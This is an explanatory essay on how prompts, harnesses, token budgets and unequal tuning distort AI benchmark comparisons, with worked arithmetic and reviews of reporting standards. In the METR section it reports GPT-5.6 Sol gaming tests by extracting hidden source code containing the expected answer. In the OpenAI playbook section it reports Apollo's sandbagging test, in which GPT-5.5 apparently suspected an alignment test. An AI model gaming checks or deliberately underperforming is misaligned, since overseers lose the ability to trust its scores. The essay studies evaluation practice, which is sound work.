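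The study counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model received no feedback. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The study therefore measures whether a model can produce a right answer, but not always whether it can identify that answer among its submissions.

AISI's summary post reports an improvement of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which is more than the table shows for the programming benchmarks because the post measures from a budget of one million tokens. The table's gains are measured from budgets seven to 16 times as large. Published limits for TerminalBench range from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, so the usual budget looks badly inadequate if the reader takes it to be near the low end and almost sufficient if near the high end.

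On HealthBench, the performance of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model answering a medical question has little to check its answer against. AISI also says that a poorly suited harness or the limits of the grading model may have caused the plateau.

Although performance plateaued when a model worked longer, giving it several fresh starts helped a lot. When McFadyen and colleagues counted each HealthBench answer as a pass or a fail and divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one pass rose from 50% to 78%. They call their results a conservative lower bound because they used simple, general methods and didn't tailor a harness to each benchmark.

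Newer models generally made better use of a long attempt. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. Newer generations improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less reliably by using fewer tokens. Splitting the budget into ten attempts, however, helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. Kendall's tau between release date and the benefit of splitting ranged from −0.33 to −0.73, though with six models these values are only suggestive.

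### How a fixed budget affects comparisons and trends

Giving every model the same budget can bias a comparison, even though it seems as fair as giving them all the same prompt. If an older model has levelled off at a million tokens and a newer one is still improving, a test that stops there understates the newer model's capabilities more. The gap between them then looks too small, and the ranking could even be wrong.

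A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI compared how long 289 cyber and software tasks take people with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve them, and found that longer tasks needed more tokens. Its post describes the relationship as proportional, which would mean that a one-hour task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But the post's own illustration is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

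The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time. At the current frontier, it estimates this length at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40–50 days with the larger budget and 67–91 days with the smaller one.

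AISI's earlier estimate, which covered models since late 2024 and also used a budget of 2.5 million tokens, was a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The choice of period therefore changed the estimate about as much as the choice of budget did, so neither the old figure nor the new one is the definitive rate of progress.

A time limit can have a similar effect on comparisons between harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the original time limit on Terminal-Bench tasks and found that most of the gap between harnesses disappeared, because the slower harness had mainly needed more time. Slowness is still a disadvantage for someone paying by the hour, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't do the tasks.

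A larger budget doesn't always improve results on security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some rivals, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. Evaluators therefore have to test separately for each benchmark whether a budget is large enough. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

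### METR's small set of harnesses

METR publishes a widely cited measure of AI progress called the time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The measure is useful only if models from different companies and years are comparable, so METR can't build the best possible harness for each one.

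METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that involves more elicitation than a single shared prompt but much less than an unrestricted search for P\*. For each model, METR uses a small development set to choose among a few harnesses and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

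METR mostly uses two harnesses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds other copies of the model that give advice, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. Preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using one harness for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, the developers' own coding agents, and that its harness is "almost certainly worse". The post calls that harness Inspect, but Inspect is the general software on which METR runs its harnesses. METR had tested both agents, and in February METR (2026) compared them with its own harnesses again, resampling the results many times to see how often each came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code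 practically tied with METR's ReAct harness, beating it in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5% of them.

METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising the limit from eight million to 32 million barely changed the result. This is decent evidence that METR's harnesses weren't lowering those two models' scores on its tasks. The same may not hold for other models or benchmarks, since CAIS found that Codex did raise the GPT models' scores on SWE-bench Pro.

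Even a small, stable set of harnesses has to change eventually. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move to new evaluation software. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR re-estimated 14 models and published both sets of results, so that readers can compare new and old models within the same system.

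These measurements are also reaching the limits of the tasks they rely on. METR warns that the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks give unreliable estimates above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

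### When a developer supplies the setup guide

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" when they test its models' capabilities, and to run at least one baseline in the software that users are likely to have, not only in a stripped-down interface.

There is a good case for using the developer's recommended settings in tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer knows how it trained the model and which settings the model depends on, and an evaluator who has to discover them may run out of time. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber tests when the harness compacts long histories. An evaluator who didn't know that could easily underestimate the risk.

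But the guide can make comparisons less fair. If OpenAI supplies detailed advice and another company supplies none, the OpenAI model is elicited more thoroughly, and its lead may partly reflect better documentation. METR reports Sol's behaviour in METR's own ReAct harness, so the guide apparently didn't replace its usual setup. Evaluators could run a model in both the shared harness and the setup its developer recommends, then use the shared-harness result for comparisons and the better of the two for judging danger.

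The developer's incentives may also differ from those on a public leaderboard. OpenAI benefited from a higher score on ARC-AGI-3, but a high score in a test for dangerous capabilities can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. A developer could therefore leave out its most effective techniques, and an outsider would find that hard to detect. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but the possibility is a good reason to treat a developer's guide as a minimum, as OpenAI proposes, and to try to improve on it.

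With Sol, how METR treated cheating had a huge effect on the result. METR caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depends on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
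|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR adds that the wording of the harness's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the setup could raise or lower the estimate.

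METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

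## Why scores obtained with unequal effort cannot be compared

A developer's setup guide is only one way a model can get more elicitation than its rivals. Elicitation was also unequal in Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 and in the widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In all such cases, simple arithmetic shows how much of a lead comes from the extra effort.

### What a mixed comparison adds up to

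Call the tuned model A and the baseline B. A mixed comparison takes S(A, P\*), A's score with the prompt tuned for it, and subtracts S(B, P0), B's score with the standard prompt. Adding and subtracting A's own standard-prompt score gives

S(A, P\*) − S(B, P0) = [S(A, P0) − S(B, P0)] + [S(A, P\*) − S(A, P0)]

The first bracket is the gap under the standard prompt. The second is A's elicitation gain, which doesn't involve B. If prompting adds five points to A's score, it adds five points to A's lead over every untuned model, however much those models would have gained from the same work.

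| Comparison | Gap in the shared setup | Elicitation gain | Headline gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra over GPT-4 on MMLU | −2.7 | 6.34 | 3.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 54.9 | 37.2 | 92.1 |

Ultra's gain turned a deficit into a lead, while Astra's enlarged a lead that was already huge. A reader who sees only the headline gap can't tell whether the gain created the lead or enlarged it.

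The same gap also equals A's lead when both models are tuned, plus B's elicitation gain. A mixed comparison therefore overstates that lead by the size of B's gain.

When only one model's prompt has been tuned, the comparison still supports a conclusion if the other model scores higher. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.3% with HELM's plain prompt, and GPT-4o scored 71.1% with the best of five prompting methods. Tuning Claude's prompt could only widen that lead, because the tuner can keep the plain prompt if nothing beats it. Replacing GPT-4o's tuned prompt with the plain one would also widen the lead.

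Often nobody can do the subtraction, because nobody has published A's standard score. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, each team picks its own model and harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that entries built on Claude Sonnet 4 differed by as many as 99 solved tasks depending on the harness, more than twice the spread among the top 30 entries. That figure also includes differences in the teams' engineering effort, so it doesn't isolate the harness's effect, but it does show that a leaderboard score depends on more than the model.

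### GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro

The HELM re-run by Aali and colleagues has both scores for every model, so it can serve as a worked example. These are the MMLU-Pro scores of two of its models, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 62.2 | 66.1 | −3.9 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 60.7 | 70.3 | −9.6 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 67.6 | 75.3 | −7.7 |
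| BFRS | 71.1 | 75.4 | −4.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 68.7 | 75.3 | −6.6 |
| GEPA | 73.2 | 69.5 | +3.7 |

Excluding GEPA, GPT-4o trails Gemini by 3.9 points with the standard prompt and by 4.3 when each model has its best prompt, which BFRS produced for both. But GPT-4o's best score is 5.0 points above Gemini's standard score (in the formula, −3.9 + 8.9 = 5.0). Someone promoting Gemini could tune only Gemini's prompt and report a lead of 13.2 points. The two mixed comparisons differ by 18.2 points, the sum of the two models' elicitation gains.

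A significance test wouldn't detect the unequal effort. The 5.0-point lead is larger than its margin of error of about 4.1 points, so it would count as significant. The test checks whether the gap would persist on a new sample of questions, and it probably would, because GPT-4o would have the better prompt on those questions too.

When GEPA optimises the prompts for both models, GPT-4o leads by 3.7 points. That lead is close to the margin of error, so it may be partly luck. GEPA also seems to have done badly on Gemini, which scored 5.8 points lower with its GEPA prompt than with an ordinary request for a chain of thought. Giving both models the same treatment rules out a mixed comparison, but different treatments may still produce different rankings.

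### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

A tuned score can also be too high by luck if a researcher measures it on the same questions used to choose the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this bias does not come from the model learning the answers. Its size depends on the number of prompts and questions.

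Suppose a researcher tries 16 prompts that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) states that the highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. So the top-scoring prompt will score about 1.77 × 4.6 = 8.1 points above its true score. The researcher would report 78%, although every prompt's true score is 70%.

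Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, because all 16 prompts face the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score together, and that doesn't help any prompt beat the others. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts matters. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias becomes

bias = 1.77 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, it is 3.6 points. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, it would be 2.6 points for independent errors and 1.1 for correlated ones.

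Hu and Tang measured the effect in real optimisers. They used GEPA to tune prompts for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with only 16 validation questions, then tested the result on 600 questions GEPA had never used. The table shows the gain over the starting prompt, in percentage points.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on the 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
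| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two measures differed by at most three points. These results show that a score copied from an optimiser's log can be misleading. They don't cast doubt on the gains published for GEPA, which were measured on separate test sets.

The bias is smaller on larger sets of questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on the maths and law parts of MMLU-Pro. When they scored the top prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the averages were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. This overstates the bias because the reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost evenly, so some of the difference reflects the best prompt really being better than a typical one. They also chose the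 prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The top prompt's original score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above that average. That gap is probably a better estimate of the luck involved, and an error of that size matters only when two models' scores are close.

A held-out test set removes the bias, because the luck that helped a prompt win doesn't carry over to new questions. The set has to be reasonably large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. The set also has to stay unused until the methods are chosen, because picking each model's best method by its test score, as Aali and colleagues did, brings back a little of the bias.

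What a held-out set can't do is make up for unequal tuning. If A's published score comes from the questions used to choose its prompt, then on average

headline gap = gap under the standard prompt + A's elicitation gain + selection bias

and new questions remove only the last term. GPT-4o's 5.0-point lead over Gemini is an example, because neither model's optimiser had seen the test questions.

### How often a ranking survives a change of prompt

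The MMLU-Pro table contains one reversal in six rows. *Measured or Real?* tested how common reversals are when every model gets the same prompts, using 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters and four multiple-choice benchmarks. It used 16 versions of each prompt, combining four wordings with four orders of the answer options, and tested every version both without solved examples and with two.

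For each pair of models, they averaged the gap over the 16 versions and calculated one confidence interval for the zero-shot prompts and another for the two-shot prompts. They made the intervals wide enough that, 95% of the time, every interval on a benchmark should contain the true gap. They named a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead in both settings.

Of 270 model pairs, 221 had a clear winner, 33 were inconclusive, and the ranking reversed in 16. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which hides the reversal. Averaging produced a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs.

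This is fairly reassuring about most rankings. Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals. On ARC-Easy, the only benchmark where the researchers checked, its accuracy with two examples rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when they presented the examples as earlier turns of a chat rather than as part of the question. One model's trouble with one format may therefore explain nearly all of the reversals. When the researchers wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy, only one of 93 certified rankings reversed.

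The method's guarantee covers only prompts that every model has answered. To test what happens when the prompts differ, the researchers compared each model with itself, giving each side a different half of the 16 prompts. The true gap is zero, so any winner is an error. Averaging over the two settings produced a false winner in 18.7% of these tests, and requiring both settings to agree reduced that to 3.6%. Adding more questions wouldn't fix this, because the difference comes from the prompts. A mixed comparison is an extreme version of this test, in which one side uses the best prompts somebody could find.

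### Shared prompts, averages and equal tuning

There are three common ways to avoid a mixed comparison, and each answers a different question.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | Which model does best with this prompt? | The prompt may suit some models better |
| Average over many shared prompts | Which model does best with a typical prompt from this pool? | An average can hide a reversal and depends on the pool |
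| Equal tuning effort for each model | Which model does best once somebody has tuned its prompt? | The same effort may bring out more of one model's ability |

A shared prompt takes little effort and is easy to repeat, and it is enough when one model is far ahead. But it can suit some models better than others, and this problem gets worse when the models share a whole harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only six. Opus did worst in ReAct, the simplest harness, so using ReAct for every model would have lowered Opus's score far more than GPT-5.5's.

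The 28-point difference excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the effect.

Averaging scores over many prompts suits a model whose users will all write their own prompts. But the average includes prompts that any user would drop after one try. In the MTEB experiment, one reasonable-looking prompt ruined an embedding model's search score, and a few prompts like that could greatly lower a model's average. The choice of prompts to average can also favour a model, just as the choice of a single prompt can.

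Sadjoli and colleagues recommend that companies choosing a model for an application tune the candidates equally. But "equal" could mean the same number of prompts tried, tokens spent or hours of human work, and these can give different answers. Even with a fixed budget, the choice of optimiser matters. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared six optimisers on five models at the same budget. The paper's own optimiser came first on all five, but every optimiser that came second on one model finished fourth or worse on another. An evaluator who had used one of those runners-up for every model would have tuned some models well and others badly.

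The size of the tuning budget can also change which model ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating performance as a curve that depends on this budget. In their maths results, Phi-3.5 leads Qwen2.5-3B by 1.4 points with the default prompt, but Qwen2.5-3B leads by 1.2 points after tuning with 1.5 million tokens and by 2.8 points with 6.5 million. These are small differences between small models, but they show that the result of an equal-effort comparison can depend on how much effort both models get. Equal effort can also bring very unequal gains, as Lesort and colleagues found with chess puzzles.

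If the purpose of a comparison is clear, it determines which remedy to use. Otherwise, it makes sense to run the comparison twice, once with a shared prompt and once with equal tuning effort for each model, and to trust the ranking if it is the same both times.

### Small and specialised models

A mixed comparison can also make a model look worse than it is. This happens when a researcher runs a small or specialised model with a plain prompt and takes the frontier model's score from a heavily tuned run. The baseline then includes an elicitation gain that the small model's score lacks.

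Small models can have the most to lose from this. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored 44.9% with HELM's plain prompt and 68.6% with its best one, a gain of 23.7 points. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its deficit depends on who gets a tuned prompt:

| Prompts | Qwen3 4B (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 44.9 | 66.1 | 21.2 |
| Only Gemini tuned | 44.9 | 75.4 | 30.5 |
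| Both tuned | 68.6 | 75.4 | 6.8 |

A company that saw only the middle row would probably pay for the larger model. If it also saw the bottom row, it might decide that 6.8 points weren't worth the extra cost.

With specialised models, the tuning has often favoured the specialised model instead, as it did when Med-PaLM 2 first beat GPT-4. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in ten medical language models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Developers had made each one by training a general open model, such as Llama 2, further on medical text. Each medical model differs from its general original only in that training, so comparing the two is an unusually clean test.

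The researchers tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples on validation questions for each model separately, then ran the best one on the test questions. With three solved examples, the medical model was significantly better than its parent in 12.4% of cases on tests of medical knowledge, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. On questions about clinical notes, it was better in 26.7% of cases and worse in 56.7%.

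The researchers also tested the mixed comparison directly. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the benefit of medical training can look substantially larger when only the medical model gets a tailored prompt and nobody checks for statistical significance.

Medical training may help in some cases, since Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B beat their parent model on most of the clinical-note tasks when the prompt contained no examples. The prompt search also wasn't quite equal, because the researchers kept the recommended prompt format for medical models that had one and varied only the examples. The fixed format could have held those models back, although BioMistral-7B also had a fixed format and was the only model to beat its parent consistently on medical knowledge.

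In academic papers, a baseline that is too weak may be the more common problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's capability index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that gave their test dates and had a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may depend heavily on how the study estimated the missing dates. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A specialised model that beats such a baseline may have beaten an old model, a badly prompted one or both.

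### People as the other side of the comparison

People also do better with preparation, time, good tools and a reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore warns that weak elicitation can lead testers to underestimate human performance as well as a model's. If a model gets its best harness and a person gets one unprepared attempt, the gap between their scores includes what the model gained from elicitation but not what the person could have gained. Gemini Ultra's lead over human experts on MMLU, for instance, depended on more elaborate prompting.

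One answer is to match the conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, solved examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. This has the same weakness as giving different models the same prompt, because identical conditions may be natural for one side and awkward for the other. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites earlier research which found that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's ability. A text-only format or an unfamiliar tool could also hide a person's ability.

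The other answer is to elicit strong performance from people too. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the subject. It paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before they began. They had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code.

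At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. That is a reasonable way to represent a strong expert, but it brings back the bias from choosing the best of several prompts. If two experts are equally good, the better of their two attempts will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above their average score. An AI system with only one attempt per task would be compared with a baseline that reflects this luck as well as the experts' skill.

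## How to report elicitation effort

*TasteVal* discloses that its human baseline is the better of at least two attempts, so readers can allow for this. Most published model scores come with much less detail, so readers often can't tell how much of a lead came from prompting. OpenAI, independent researchers and government institutes have proposed what evaluators should disclose. Their advice overlaps enough that one short record can cover most of it.

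### OpenAI's playbook

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state what claim they are testing and to choose a harness that fits it. It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, budget, cost, and why the setup is a fair test of the claim |
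| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | All of those shared conditions, the cost and any known limitations |
| Safeguards: a system's protections are good enough | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | Which safeguards were on, how the testers attacked them, the harness and the budget |

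A strong-elicitation claim requires S(M, P\*), and a controlled comparison with one shared harness requires S(M, P0). OpenAI wants evaluators to label a comparison of systems that each have their own optimised setup as a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison. Neither label would fit Google's headline comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, because only Ultra had the more elaborate setup.

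For tasks that someone can attempt repeatedly, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then

expected cost per success = c / p

An attack that costs $2 per attempt and works 5% of the time costs $40 per success on average. A report that gave only the 5% would make the attack sound much harder than it is. The $40 figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A 5% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19, in which case paying for more attempts gains nothing. Evaluators have to run each task several times to distinguish these cases.

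OpenAI wants reports to say how evaluators checked for problems that distort scores, such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and test questions that were in the training data. Another such problem is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Reporting only the prompt and budget wouldn't reveal a problem like this, so evaluators need to report these checks too.

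The playbook asks evaluators to include Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, when they test OpenAI's models, which is reasonable because many users will run the models that way. It also suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents in general, which is harder to accept as neutral. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS found that three GPT models scored four to 15 points higher in Codex than in a simpler harness, but it didn't run Claude in Codex. OpenAI would also gain commercially if Codex became the standard harness. A fairer option, which OpenAI's own advice allows, is to choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance that includes a rival's agent and an independent one.

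### What STREAM requires and what three reports left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist, with two levels of credit, for the model reports that developers publish about their safety tests. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, though most of its elicitation requirements would suit any benchmark.

To meet the minimum requirement, a developer must list the elicitation methods used in each test, covering how the testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, which tools and harness it had, and any extra training. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the testers designed the prompts (with examples if possible), the data for any extra training, the limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings such as temperature.

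STREAM doesn't explicitly require developers to report how many prompts they tried or how many hours they worked, though its sample text for an imaginary developer includes hours. A developer could probably get full credit without saying how many prompts it tried before settling on the final one.

Another requirement is to report results under alternative testing conditions or to state that nobody ran any. STREAM illustrates this with invented scores:

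| Elicitation | Token and time limits | Sampling | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3 |
| Additional scaffolding | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6 |
| Additional scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7 |

This is close to what readers need, because the standard score stays visible beside the higher ones. The last row is less helpful because it changes both the limits and the sampling, so nobody can tell which produced the extra 11.1 points. "Best of 5" here means that the testers generate five answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which requires the answer key. That is a fair way to show what a model might produce, but the result isn't comparable with a mean.

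Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria the reviewers summarised. None met the elicitation criterion. Developers often gave some basic information, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a better-tailored setup would have raised the scores.

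One of their examples shows how a single setting can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology lab troubleshooting test where the model picks one correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version where the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, though the questions were also slightly different. OpenAI disclosed the format and used it for both models, so this wasn't a mixed comparison, but the easier format may have been too easy to separate them.

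The review covers only three reports, all more than a year old and published before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers had probably disclosed less. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM. The reviewers showed their findings to the companies before finishing, and they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

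### Missing settings in 102,000 results

A much larger study suggests that the problem goes well beyond safety tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum response length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing.

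The check is both too lenient and too harsh for judging elicitation. It is too lenient because, on an ordinary benchmark, it requires only the temperature and the maximum length. A result can pass without a recorded prompt, so readers may not know how the evaluator elicited the score even for the 3.5% of results that pass.

The database may understate what developers disclose, because a setting can be missing from it even if somebody published it. Ghosh and colleagues took many results from leaderboards and from the output of evaluation software, so they could easily have missed a temperature given in the appendix of a PDF. This may partly explain their most striking comparison, which covers 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Anyone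 comparing scores in such a database still has to deal with these gaps, even if developers disclosed the settings elsewhere.

Readers can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among the rest, scores from different parties differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of pairs. When Ghosh and colleagues counted only groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

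The second figure is alarming, but those 181 groups are a tiny part of the collection. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, two honest evaluations can differ by five points by chance alone. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether chance, the prompt or the harness caused a difference.

### Guidance from NIST and the international network

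The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and the comment period closed on 31 March. The international network of government institutes cited the January version in its own document in July, and the guidance still appears to be a draft. In November NIST asked for comments on a separate draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

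NIST divides AI 800-2 into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The network takes three principles for test design from it. Comparability means that scores for different models can be meaningfully compared, external validity means that test conditions resemble real use, and cost control means weighing thoroughness against money and staff time. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same plain prompt helps comparability, but that prompt may not resemble how anyone actually uses the models.

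The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with this conflict by separating how models generate answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Whether the prompt should be the same depends on the purpose, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model can do.

The network explains this useful distinction badly. It recommends keeping prompts fixed when evaluators are testing whether a certain prompt suits one model better, although such a test has to vary something. The sensible reading is that evaluators should hold everything constant except what they are testing. Scoring every model in the same way can also favour some models. The first extraction rule in *ABCD* found the answers of most models but missed many from two DeepSeek models.

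The network is more demanding than STREAM about failed attempts. Each time evaluators change the prompt or a setting, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also list the settings they tried and rejected, so that readers can judge how hard they looked for a good setup and how much the best score may owe to luck.

The network also advises comparing a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap, which can reveal a faulty host or a broken setting. But the developer may have tuned its prompt heavily. If so, and evaluators keep adjusting their setup until they match the published score, their supposedly standard score will also reflect the developer's elicitation effort.

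The document is mainly for outside evaluators running automated tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces it as the network's first best-practice guidance. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other guides, including AI 800-2.

Besides disclosing how they ran a finished test, evaluators should preregister it, which means publishing their plan before they start. This would make it harder to adjust the plan once the scores are in. A plan could state, for instance, how many prompts each model will get. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose preregistration for AI evaluations and note that a company can flatter its system by publishing only the comparisons it wins. Their protocol lets evaluators change the plan later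 if they document and justify the change. Preregistration is not yet common, and the field for a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark in Ghosh and colleagues' collection.

### One record for each score

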